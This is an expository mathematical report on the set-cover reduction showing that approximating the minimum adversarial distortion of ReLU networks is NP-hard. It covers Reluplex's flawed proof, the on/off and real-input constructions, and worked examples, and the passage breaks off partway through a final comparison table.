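# The set-cover proof that the minimum adversarial distortion of ReLU networks is hard to approximate

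## What the theorem says and the ideas it rests on

A neural network that classifies images will often change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network's minimum adversarial distortion at a given input is the size of the smallest alteration that changes its answer. No attack, known or unknown, can succeed with a smaller alteration, so this number provides a guarantee that testing against known attacks cannot. Computing it exactly takes far too long on networks of realistic size, so the practical question is whether a fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a known factor of the true value.

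Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a ReLU network's minimum adversarial distortion to within a factor much below the logarithm of the problem's size. The theorem applies to one common way of measuring distortion. Their proof builds a network from an instance of set cover, a well-studied problem with the same limit on efficient approximation.

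### Networks, distortions and certified bounds

A ReLU network alternates between affine maps, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add constants, and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative coordinate with zero. For an input y, the last affine map outputs a single number F(y), whose sign determines the network's decision. For a classifier with many classes, F can be the score of a rival class minus the score of the currently predicted class. The given input x has F(x) ≤ 0, and an adversarial point is any y with F(y) > 0.

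Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

F(y1, y2) = max(0, y1) + max(0, y2) − 1.

At x = (0, 0) the output is −1. To flip the decision, the positive parts of the two inputs must add up to more than 1. In the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates, a change just above 1 is enough, so the minimum adversarial distortion r0 is 1. A change of exactly 1 gives F = 0, which does not count as a flip, so r0 is strictly an infimum, the limit that the sizes of successful changes approach, and need not be the size of any one of them. In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change, the same network has r0 = 1/2, because both inputs can change at once. In the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, r0 is about 0.71.

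A certified lower bound is a radius r within which an algorithm has proved that there is no adversarial point. For the little network, 0.4 is a valid certified lower bound in ℓ1. The bound 0 is always valid, but it is useless. The ratio r0/r measures the quality of a bound, and for r = 0.4 it is 2.5. An algorithm has approximation factor α if this ratio never exceeds α for any network and any input. Finding that a program's bounds are within a factor of three on every network tested therefore doesn't establish an approximation factor of three, which requires a proof that covers all networks and inputs.

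### Exact verification is NP-complete

P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution is in P. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. It is easy to check whether a given assignment satisfies every clause, but nobody knows a fast way to find one that does.

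A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another, in polynomial time, so that the answers agree. If 3-SAT reduces to some problem, a fast algorithm for that problem would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, it would also give fast algorithms for all of NP, and P would equal NP, which almost no one in the field expects. Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT in this sense are called NP-hard, and those that also belong to NP are called NP-complete.

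An exact verifier decides whether an adversarial point exists in a given region. With one of these in hand, repeated halving of the radius homes in on r0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built such a verifier and argued in an appendix that the underlying problem is NP-complete. Their reduction starts from 3-SAT and gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes the expression

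1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and equals 0 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up the clause values, and the total reaches the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

But a network accepts fractions. If every input is 1/2, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause value is 1, so every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues saw this problem and added a device to force each input close to 0 or 1. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and the reduction requires the result to lie between 0 and ε.

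Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the device does not work. At x = 2ε its value is 0, which meets the requirement. For any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 meets it too, so the input with 1/2 in every place is still accepted. Their replacement is max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the adversarial input itself as the short proof, but they didn't show that its real-valued entries could be written with a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time if there is one. The missing limit on the number of digits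 then follows from a standard fact about linear programs. An extended version of the *Reluplex* paper also repaired the proof of hardness, but by Sälzer and Lange's account it left this second gap open. Their own repairs first appeared in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which also proves that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, using two ReLU units for each variable and one for each clause. It also remains NP-hard for deeper networks in which every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

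So when Weng and colleagues wrote, the literature contained a true statement with a faulty proof. They cited it together with *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which showed that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard and credited the result essentially to Katz and colleagues. The 2018 theorem is unaffected because its reduction begins from set cover and does not rely on the faulty proof. The reduction does use much the same building blocks. A warm-up version with on/off inputs uses the clause expression, and the version with real inputs uses the device with ε, with one sign changed. With that change, the device's value is above zero only when the input exceeds 1 − ε. The proof counts only values above zero, so an input of 1/2 no longer counts.

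Some NP-hard problems are easy to approximate, so NP-completeness does not settle whether a good estimate is possible. Weng and colleagues give the example of MAX-CUT, which asks for a division of a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, yet a simple algorithm always achieves at least half of the maximum number of edges. Minimum adversarial distortion might have been similar, hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate within a guaranteed factor of two.

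### Theorem 3.1

The paper appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Most of it concerns two fast algorithms for computing certified lower bounds, and the hardness result comes first as motivation. Theorem 3.1 states that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the ℓ1 ReLU robustness verification problem on networks with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In the abstract, Weng and colleagues rule out a factor of 0.99 ln n, which is about 9 for ten thousand neurons and a little under 14 for a million. These figures only give a sense of scale, since the theorem concerns what happens as n increases without limit. Because ln n eventually exceeds any fixed number, the theorem also rules out every constant factor.

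The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm, as the paper states just before the theorem, although the discussion leading up to it defines r0 for a general ℓp norm. Other norms need separate arguments. The theorem also uses n for the number of neurons, while the proof uses n for the number of elements in a set-cover instance. How far apart these two numbers can be depends on the size of the network that the proof builds. From here on, n is the number of elements and N is the number of ReLU units.

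In their acknowledgements, Weng and colleagues thank the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein for suggesting the use of set cover, and Dana Moshkovitz for references. The proof relies on Moshkovitz's theorem on set cover.

### Lower estimates, upper estimates and attacks

The theorem is stated for certified lower bounds, but it also applies to upper bounds, because a lower bound with a guaranteed factor can be converted into an upper bound with the same factor. If r0 is the true minimum distortion and an algorithm always returns a number r with r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0, then αr lies between r0 and αr0. Conversely, dividing an upper bound that never exceeds αr0 by α gives a lower bound that is never less than r0/α. For example, with α = 5 and a true distortion of 10, the lower bound falls between 2 and 10, and five times that number falls between 10 and 50. Weng and colleagues prove this for the size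 of a set cover and then apply the same reasoning to networks.

The theorem also applies to attacks. If an attack were guaranteed to find an adversarial point within α times the minimum distance, dividing the distance to that point by α would give a certified lower bound. So if no fast algorithm can produce the bound, no fast attack can have the guarantee. The theorem is stronger than a statement about attacks alone because it also rules out a fast way to estimate the minimum distance without finding an adversarial point.

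Proofs of this kind use a gap problem, in which r0 is guaranteed to be either at most r or larger than αr, and the task is to decide which. Suppose r0 is either at most 2 or more than 10, so that the gap is 5. An algorithm with approximation factor 4 could then distinguish the two cases. Its certified lower bound is at most 2 in the first case, because it cannot exceed r0, and more than 10/4 = 2.5 in the second. If the gap problem is NP-hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm can have a factor of 4 unless P = NP. A proof that approximation is hard therefore needs a reduction that produces only instances where r0 is at most r or larger than αr.

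### Set cover and the greedy algorithm

An instance of set cover consists of d sets whose union is a universe of n elements. The task is to pick as few of the sets as possible while still containing every element, and t0 denotes the smallest number that suffices. The example used throughout has the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets

S1 = {1, 2}, S2 = {2, 3}, S3 = {1, 3}.

No single set contains all three elements, but any two sets together do, so t0 = 2. If we could take half of each set, every element would be covered by two halves, for a total of only 1.5 sets. Set cover doesn't allow fractional choices, but this will cause difficulty later because a network that accepts fractional inputs does allow them unless it is built to prevent them.

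Finding t0 exactly is NP-hard. A simple alternative is the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly takes the set that covers the most uncovered elements until none are left. On the example, it takes S1, then either of the other two sets, and finds the optimum. On other inputs it can use more sets than necessary. Suppose a universe of 14 elements is split into disjoint sets of sizes 8, 4 and 2, and two additional sets each contain half of each of those three. The two additional sets have 7 elements each and together cover the universe. The greedy algorithm first takes the set of 8. It then takes the set of 4, since either additional set would now cover only 3 new elements, and finishes with the set of 2, using three sets when two are enough. Continuing the pattern up to a set of size 1,024 gives 2,046 elements, for which the greedy algorithm uses ten sets while the optimum stays at two.

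It can never do much worse than this. The course note *Set Cover (unweighted version)* gives the guarantee as 1 + ln n, and the proof is short. At every stage the t0 sets of the best cover contain all the uncovered elements between them, so at least one of them contains a fraction 1/t0 or more of what is uncovered. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps the number of uncovered elements is therefore at most

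n(1 − 1/t0)^k < n·e^(−k/t0).

When k reaches t0 ln n, the right-hand side falls to 1, so fewer than one element remains uncovered and every element is therefore covered. Rounding k up to a whole number adds at most one set, so the greedy cover has at most t0 ln n + 1 sets, which is no more than (ln n + 1)t0.

A finer analysis by Petr Slavík, cited in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover* (Moshkovitz, 2015), shows that the greedy factor is ln n − ln ln n plus a constant. Since ln ln n becomes negligible beside ln n as n grows, the greedy algorithm itself achieves a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Taken literally, the sentence "no polynomial-time algorithm gives a (1 − o(1)) ln n-approximation" is therefore false for set cover. The hardness theorems establish that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is hard for each fixed ε > 0,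 however small. Theorem 3.1 inherits its hardness from them and should be read the same way.

### How the matching hardness arrived

It took about twenty years to show that no fast algorithm beats the greedy algorithm by more than a small margin. Lund and Yannakakis, in *On the Hardness of Approximating Minimization Problems*, ruled out any factor of c log₂ n with c below 1/4, which is a bound of roughly 0.36 ln n. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, raised the bound to (1 − ε) ln n, which is about the factor the greedy algorithm achieves.

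Both results assumed more than P ≠ NP. Their reductions produce instances that are more than polynomially larger than the starting formula, so they do not show that a fast approximation for set cover would imply P = NP. Feige's reduction shows that it would give algorithms for all of NP that run in time n^O(log log n), a little slower than polynomial. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist, but assuming that they don't is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. According to Moshkovitz, the best factor anyone had ruled out under P ≠ NP alone was about 0.2 ln n.

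Two papers together raised the constant from 0.2 to 1. The 2012 conference version of Moshkovitz's paper gave a polynomial-time reduction that achieved the constant 1 if a certain conjecture held. Shortly afterwards, Dinur and Steurer (2014), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved the part of the conjecture that the reduction needed. Together, the papers show that it is NP-hard to approximate set cover to within (1 − ε) ln n, for every ε > 0. Theorem 3.1 needs this result to have the constant 1 in front of ln n while assuming only that P ≠ NP. Weng and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the result, but those papers give a smaller constant.

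A formula of length m becomes a set-cover instance of size m^O(1/ε), so the instances grow very quickly as ε approaches zero and the factor (1 − ε) ln n approaches ln n. Moshkovitz notes that this growth is unavoidable if 3-SAT requires exponential time (an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis), because an algorithm running in about 2^(n^ε) time achieves the factor (1 − ε) ln n. Under the same hypothesis, Weng and colleagues add a corollary that, for some fixed constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm running in 2^o(n^c) time achieves the factor in Theorem 3.1. The set-cover results supply such a c for each fixed ε, but c shrinks along with ε.

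The gap comes from probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs. An unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that violates only one of them, which is too small a difference for proving that approximation is hard. The PCP theorem enlarges this difference. In the form that Weng and colleagues quote, it converts a formula into a collection of tests, each of which reads only a constant number of bits of a proof. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test; otherwise, every proof fails at least half of them.

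To turn this into set cover, Lund and Yannakakis used a version with two provers who answer separate questions and cannot confer. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) explains the construction step by step. Each possible answer to each question becomes a set, and each possible pair of questions gets its own block of elements to cover. Two answers that agree correspond to a set and its complement within the block, so together they cover it. Answers that disagree correspond to sets that overlap so irregularly that covering the block takes a great many of them. If the formula is satisfiable, the provers can answer consistently throughout, and one set per question is enough. If it is unsatisfiable, a small number of sets will not contain an agreeing pair for most blocks, so the cover has to be far larger.

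Feige's sharper version, which Moshkovitz follows, replaces the set and its complement with partitions of the block into D parts. The D parts of one partition cover the block. Parts taken from different partitions behave like random sets, and each covers about 1/D of the elements still uncovered. After k such parts, a fraction of roughly e^(−k/D) remains uncovered, so covering a block of u elements takes about D ln u parts from different partitions, compared with D parts from a single partition. The ratio is ln u, and the arithmetic is the same as in the analysis of the greedy algorithm.

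## The network with on/off inputs

Weng and colleagues first prove their theorem for networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1. Changing such an input means flipping some of its coordinates, and the ℓ1 size of the change is the number of flips. The proof takes a few lines, but it fails when inputs can be fractions, and how it fails explains why the network for real inputs has to be more complicated.

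### Building the network

Take a set-cover instance with n elements and sets S_1 to S_d. The network has one input u_j for each set, and u_j = 1 means that S_j is chosen. Let T_i be the collection of sets that contain element i, and let c_i be the sum of u_j over the sets in T_i, so that c_i counts the chosen sets containing i. For each element the network computes

v_i = 1 − max(0, 1 − c_i).

This is the clause expression from *Reluplex*, with as many inputs as there are sets in T_i, so v_i is 1 if some chosen set contains i and 0 otherwise. A last ReLU unit combines the results:

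F(u) = max(0, v_1 + … + v_n − n + 1).

When the chosen sets cover every element, the sum is n and the output is 1. If they miss any element, the sum is at most n − 1 and the output is 0. The given input x is all zeros, so no set is chosen and F(x) = 0.

In the three-set example, S1 = {1, 2}, S2 = {2, 3} and S3 = {1, 3}, so c_1 = u_1 + u_3, c_2 = u_1 + u_2 and c_3 = u_2 + u_3.

| Input (u_1, u_2, u_3) | v_1, v_2, v_3 | Sum | Output | Distance from x |
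|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The other single sets behave like S1, and the other pairs like S1 and S2. The nearest adversarial point is therefore at distance 2, the size of the smallest cover.

### Adversarial points are covers

The same holds for every instance. Suppose first that some r sets form a cover. Setting their inputs to 1 and the rest to 0 makes every v_i equal to 1, because every element belongs to a chosen set. The output is then 1, so this input is an adversarial point at distance r.

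Let y be any adversarial point. The network's output at y is above zero, so the sum of the v_i exceeds n − 1. Each v_i is 0 or 1, so all n of them must be 1. Every element therefore belongs to some set with y_j = 1, so these sets form a cover. The number of these sets is the distance from x to y. Hence r0 = t0.

Weng and colleagues state the two directions, completeness and soundness, as claims without proof. Their text has some slips that do not affect the result. In the soundness claim, they call the same number t in one place and r in another. They also remark that the number of sets containing an element equals the number of chosen sets, which is false at (1, 0, 0) in the example, where two sets contain element 1 but only one set is chosen.

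Because r0 = t0, a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated r0 to within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n on these networks would approximate set cover equally well, which Dinur and Steurer ruled out unless P = NP. The network has N = n + 1 ReLU units, and ln(n + 1) exceeds ln n by less than 1/n, so the bound is nearly the same whether it is stated in terms of the number of elements or the number of neurons.

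### Other results for on/off inputs

The same question comes up in research on explaining a model's decisions. For example, someone refused a loan might ask for the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding the fewest on/off inputs to flip to change the decision is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is easy without a hidden layer, because flipping the inputs that move the output most is enough.

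Their proof of hardness starts from vertex cover, which asks for the fewest nodes of a graph that touch every edge. This is a special case of set cover in which the elements are edges and each node is the set of edges that meet there, so every element belongs to exactly two sets. (The three-set example is vertex cover on a triangle.) Vertex cover is enough to show that the exact problem is hard, but it could not have produced a logarithmic gap, because a simple algorithm approximates it within a factor of two. The algorithm repeatedly picks an edge that no chosen node touches and chooses both of its ends, until every edge is touched. The picked edges share no nodes, and any cover needs at least one end of each, so the algorithm chooses at most twice as many nodes as the smallest cover.

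In their survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report that most complexity results about such explanations assume on/off features. They note that yes/no and categorical features are common in practice, for example in predicting which employees will leave a company. They describe continuous features as largely unexplored, although the theorem of Weng and colleagues, which they restate, covers them.

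Their table also lists monotone classifiers as solvable in polynomial time. This seems to conflict with the set-cover network, which is monotone because switching on more inputs never lowers its output. Unless P = NP, the entry can hold only for a weaker goal, such as finding a change in which every flip is needed. An algorithm can easily find such a change here by starting with every input at 1 and switching inputs off one at a time, keeping each off if the output stays at 1. The result can still be far from the smallest change. If one set contains all n elements and n other sets contain one element each, switching off the large set first leaves n flips when one would be enough.

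### Allowing fractions

The formula for F also applies when the inputs are real numbers. Weng and colleagues do not analyse this case. The proofs below, derived for this report, show that r0 then becomes easy to compute, so these networks no longer provide hard instances.

For real inputs, v_i is min(1, c_i), the smaller of a constant and a linear function. It is therefore concave, meaning that at any point on the line segment between two inputs, its value is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends. Sums of concave functions are concave, so G(u) = v_1 + … + v_n is concave. An input is adversarial exactly when G exceeds n − 1. Because G is concave, every input on the segment between two adversarial inputs is also adversarial, so the adversarial region is convex.

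The nearest point of this region in ℓ1 comes from a linear program. Negative inputs never help, since raising a negative u_j to 0 makes the change smaller and lowers no v_i. The program is therefore to minimise u_1 + … + u_d subject to

- v_i ≤ 1 and v_i ≤ c_i for every element i,
- v_1 + … + v_n ≥ n − 1,
- u_j ≥ 0 for every set j.

It has n + d variables, and standard algorithms solve it exactly in polynomial time. The second condition allows the sum to equal n − 1, while an adversarial point must have a sum strictly above n − 1. This difference doesn't affect the infimum, because G is concave and equals n at the all-ones input, so a small step from any solution towards that input brings G above n − 1.

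With on/off inputs, the adversarial points are the on/off points inside this same convex region. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring whole numbers, which turns the linear program into an integer program. Some researchers build convexity into a classifier to make certification easy. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) gives an explicit formula for its classifiers' certified radii in every ℓp norm, for inputs of one designated class.

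In the three-set example, allowing fractions reduces r0 from 2 to 1. At (1, η, 0), for a small positive η, the values v_i are 1, 1 and η, so the output is η and the input is adversarial. Its distance from x is 1 + η. No input at distance 1 or less is adversarial, because G has to exceed 2. Each set contains two elements, so G is at most c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 2(u_1 + u_2 + u_3), which is at most 2 at those distances. The change can also be spread evenly, as in (0.34, 0.34, 0.34), which has a total of 1.02 and gives an output of 0.04.

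### A stricter threshold gives the fractional cover

At (1, η, 0) element 3 is barely covered at all. The network accepts this because the threshold n − 1 allows the shortfalls 1 − v_i to add up to anything less than 1. An obvious repair is to raise the threshold to n − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1:

F_ε(u) = max(0, v_1 + … + v_n − n + ε).

For on/off inputs nothing important changes. A cover now gives the output ε, anything else still gives 0, and r0 is still t0. For real inputs the shortfalls must now add up to less than ε. As ε shrinks, the minimum distortion, written r_ε, approaches the size of the smallest fractional set cover. A fractional cover gives each set a weight u_j ≥ 0 so that the weights of the sets containing any given element add up to at least 1. Its size is the total weight, and t_f denotes the smallest possible size. The precise statement is

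t_f − ε ≤ r_ε ≤ (1 − ε/n) t_f.

For the upper bound, we multiply every weight in the best fractional cover by 1 − ε/n. Every v_i is then at least 1 − ε/n, so G is at least n − ε, and the resulting point is in the adversarial region or on its edge. For the lower bound, we start with any adversarial point that has no negative inputs. For each element with v_i below 1, we raise the weight of one set containing it by 1 − v_i. This produces a fractional cover and adds less than ε to the total weight, so the original total was more than t_f − ε.

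In the example, t_f is 1.5, because a weight of 1/2 on each set is enough and twice the total weight must be at least 3. The same reasoning gives r_ε = 1.5 − ε/2 exactly, which is 1 for the original threshold and 1.45 for ε = 0.1. The distance stays below 2 however strict the threshold is.

### How far apart the two covers can be

The gap between 1.5 and 2 is small, but the general upper bound on the ratio t0/t_f is logarithmic, like the factors in the theorem. According to *A Sharp Bound on the Ratio Between Optimal Integer and Fractional Covers*, Johnson and Lovász proved that the ratio is at most 1 + ln s, where s is the size of the largest set. The same paper gives the best possible bound in terms of the number of sets. For three sets this bound is 4/3, which the example attains.

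For the on/off network, a linear program computes t_f, a certified lower bound on r0, and r0 is at most 1 + ln n times t_f. By the hardness result, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate r0 much more closely on these networks unless P = NP.

With real inputs the proof fails, because the same ratio can be about as large as the gap that the reduction has to preserve. A standard family of instances shows this. For each k, the instance has one element and one set for every string of k bits except the all-zero string. A set contains an element if the number of positions where both their strings have a 1 is odd. For k = 2 this is the three-set example again.

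The smallest cover has exactly k sets. The k sets whose labels contain a single 1 cover everything, since every element's label has a 1 somewhere. Fewer than k sets miss at least one element. An element lies outside all of them if its label solves a system of at most k − 1 homogeneous linear equations modulo 2 in k unknown bits, and such a system always has a solution other than all zeros. But each element belongs to 2^(k−1) of the 2^k − 1 sets, so giving every set weight 1/2^(k−1) produces a fractional cover of size just under 2.

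For k = 10, there are 1,023 elements and 1,023 sets. With on/off inputs, r0 is 10. With real inputs and the original threshold, raising every input to slightly more than 0.00195 flips the decision, at a total distance of about 2.

### Making fractions useless

Linear inequalities on the inputs cannot restrict them to 0 and 1, because any linear inequality that holds at both values also holds at 1/2. Sälzer and Lange note this limitation for the 3-SAT network built from the same gates. The network itself therefore has to make fractional choices useless.

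Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, built a 3-SAT network that does this for the output. Each unnegated variable z passes through the gate

2 max(0, z − 1/2) − 2 max(0, z − 1),

which is 0 up to z = 1/2 and then rises to 1 at z = 1. A mirrored gate handles negated variables. No real input to this network gives a higher output than the on/off input it rounds to.

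Suppose we put the first gate in front of every input of the set-cover network. At an adversarial point, every v_i must then be above 0, so the sets whose inputs exceed 1/2 form a cover, and r0 is at least t0/2. This removes the logarithmic loss. But an input still has an effect once it moves a little over halfway, so in the three-set example the point (1, 1/2 + η, 0) is adversarial at a distance of about 1.5. The t0/2 bound preserves only half of the gap, which would halve the constant in front of ln n. To keep the full constant, the gate must give no positive value until its input is close to 1, and the network for real inputs uses such a gate.

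## The network with real inputs

For real inputs, Weng and colleagues replace the first sum in the on/off network with a maximum and the second with a minimum. The value of each element is now the largest of the inputs of the sets that contain it, and the network then takes the smallest of these values. An extra first layer turns each input into a number that is positive only when the input is close to 1.

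### Building the network

As before, there is one input u_j for each of the d sets, and the given input x is all zeros. Let δ = 1/d. The first layer computes, for each set,

t_j = −max(0, δ − u_j) + max(0, u_j − 1 + δ).

This is the *Reluplex* device with one sign changed. It has three ranges:

| Input u_j | Value of t_j | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Below δ | u_j − δ | Negative |
| From δ to 1 − δ | 0 | Zero |
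| Above 1 − δ | u_j − 1 + δ | Positive |

So t_j is −δ when the input is 0 and δ when the input is 1. In between it is flat, and the flat part grows with the number of sets. With 100 sets it runs from 0.01 to 0.99. (The table assumes at least two sets. With one set the ranges overlap, but then there is nothing to solve.)

The next layer has one value for each element, the largest t_j among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values:

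v_i = max of t_j over the sets in T_i,

F(u) = min of v_i over all elements i.

Small groups of ReLU units can compute max and min, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). At x, every t_j is −δ, so F(x) = −1/d and x is not adversarial.

### Completeness and soundness

The proof shows that a small cover gives a nearby adversarial point (completeness) and that if every cover is large, there is no adversarial point nearby (soundness).

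To prove completeness, suppose that some r sets form a cover. Setting their inputs to 1 and leaving the rest at 0 gives t_j = δ for each chosen set. Every element belongs to a chosen set, so every v_i is δ and the output is δ, which is positive. This change to the input has ℓ1 size r.

For soundness, suppose that every cover has more than αr sets. The claim is that no point y within distance αr(1 − 1/d) of x is adversarial. Suppose that one were. Its output is the smallest v_i, so every v_i is above zero. Since v_i is the largest t_j among the sets containing i, at least one of those sets has t_j above zero, and by the table its input y_j exceeds 1 − 1/d. Pick one such set for each element, and let Q be the collection of sets picked. Q is a cover. Each set in Q adds more than 1 − 1/d to the distance, so

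|Q|(1 − 1/d) < αr(1 − 1/d),

and Q has fewer than αr sets. That contradicts the assumption.

Weng and colleagues state the soundness claim only for points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, although their definition of the problem allows any real y. The proof works without this restriction because it uses only the lower bound on y_j for the sets in Q, and a coordinate outside that range still adds its absolute value to the distance.

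The printed text also has three errors, none of which affects the argument. It defines t_j for j up to n, the number of elements, when j should run up to d. It connects the inputs u_j directly to the v_i, but its formula for v_i uses the t_j. It gives t_j as 0 outside the ranges from 0 to δ and from 1 − δ to 1, which is wrong for inputs below 0 or above 1.

The gap between the two cases is a little smaller than the gap α in set cover. Completeness gives an adversarial point within r, while soundness rules out adversarial points only up to αr(1 − 1/d), so the gap is α(1 − 1/d). Weng and colleagues do not discuss this loss of α/d, which is always less than 1. All d sets together form a cover, so if every cover has more than αr sets, then d is more than αr and therefore more than α. A loss of less than 1 is negligible because α grows like ln n.

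### The exact distance

There is no loss. The rest of this section derives statements about exact distances that do not appear in the paper. The first is that a point y is adversarial exactly when the sets with y_j > 1 − 1/d form a cover.

The soundness proof already shows that, at an adversarial point, every element belongs to a set whose input exceeds 1 − 1/d. Conversely, if the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d form a cover, then every element belongs to a set with t_j > 0, which makes every v_i, and therefore the output, positive.

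The minimum adversarial distortion follows at once:

r0 = (1 − 1/d) t0.

An adversarial point has at least t0 coordinates above 1 − 1/d, because fewer than t0 sets cannot form a cover, so its distance from x is more than (1 − 1/d)t0. We can get as close to that distance as we like by taking a smallest cover, setting its inputs to 1 − 1/d + η for a small positive η, and leaving the others at 0. This point is adversarial, at distance (1 − 1/d)t0 + ηt0. The infimum r0 is therefore (1 − 1/d)t0, and no adversarial point attains it, as in the first example of a ReLU network.

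The factor 1 − 1/d depends only on the number of sets, so it can be computed directly from the set-cover instance. If an algorithm returns a certified lower bound r with r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0, then dividing r by 1 − 1/d gives a number between t0/α and t0, which approximates the size of the smallest cover to within the same factor α. For example, if two instances have the same number of sets but their smallest covers have sizes 10 and 70, the minimum distortions of their networks also differ by a factor of exactly 7.

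The points that approach r0 have all their coordinates between 0 and 1, so the distance is the same if an attacker must stay within that range, as with image pixels. The hardness result therefore covers that version of the problem too.

### The three-set example

With S1 = {1, 2}, S2 = {2, 3} and S3 = {1, 3}, there are three sets and δ = 1/3. The output is

F = min(max(t_1, t_3), max(t_1, t_2), max(t_2, t_3)).

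The largest of the three t_j appears in two of the pairs, and the maximum of the third pair is the second-largest t_j. So F is always the second-largest t_j.

| Input | t_1, t_2, t_3 | Output | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 1/30, 1/30, −1/3 | 1/30 | 1.4 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
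| (1, 1/2, 0) | 1/3, 0, −1/3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The output is above zero only if two inputs exceed 2/3, so r0 = 4/3, which is (1 − 1/3) × 2. The point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which represents the best fractional cover, is farther away than 4/3 but is not adversarial. The point (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), at distance 2, is not adversarial either.

The new network differs most from the on/off network on the earlier instance with 1,023 sets and a smallest cover of ten. There, a total change of about 2, spread evenly over the inputs, flipped the on/off network's decision. In the new network, the same change raises the output from −1/1,023 to exactly 0. If the inputs keep rising together, the output stays at 0 until they all pass 1 − 1/1,023, at a total distance of 1,022. The nearest adversarial points raise only ten inputs, and r0 is about 9.99.

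The result does not depend on whether an output of 0 counts as a flip, even though the output is exactly 0 over a large region. If 0 counted, an input would only have to reach δ for its set to help, and the same argument would give r0 = t0/d, which in the example is 2/3, at the point (1/3, 1/3, 0). The distances would shrink, but the ratios between instances with the same number of sets would not change.

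### The max gates prevent fractional covers

The same proof gives the exact formula r0 = (1 − δ)t0 for any δ above 0 and up to 1/2. At δ = 1/2 the flat part disappears and t_j is simply u_j − 1/2, which an affine map could compute. The proof therefore doesn't need the layer that computes the t_j to deal with fractions, even though, when δ is small, that layer's values are positive only for inputs close to 1.

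The layer can therefore go. Consider the shorter function

H(y) = (min over i of max over T_i of y_j) − 1.

The network's output is −1 at the origin and is positive exactly when every element belongs to a set with y_j > 1. These sets form a cover, so an adversarial point has at least t0 coordinates above 1, where t0 is the size of a smallest cover, and its distance from the origin is more than t0. Setting the inputs for a smallest cover to 1 + η and the rest to 0 gives an adversarial point whose distance approaches t0 as η shrinks to 0. The minimum distortion r0 therefore equals t0, and the network needs no threshold layer.

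In the on/off network, a gate that opened at 1/2 preserved only half of the gap, because the network then added up the gates' values. With max and min gates, the opening point only sets the scale. If an input begins to count at θ, then r0 = θt0 for every instance, so the gap is the same for θ = 1/2 as for θ = 0.99. The small δ in the published network is needed only for the published form of the proof, which compares a point at distance r with a bound of αr(1 − δ).

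The shorter function has two kinds of gate, and they are not equally important. To separate their effects, we can put back one sum at a time. A sum over the elements needs a cap of 1 on each element's value, so that a large value for one element cannot make up for a missing one, and a threshold of n − ε, as in the stricter version of the on/off network. For the three-set example and ε = 0.1, the four combinations give:

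| Combining the sets that contain an element | Combining the elements | r0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum, above n − 0.1 | 1.45 |
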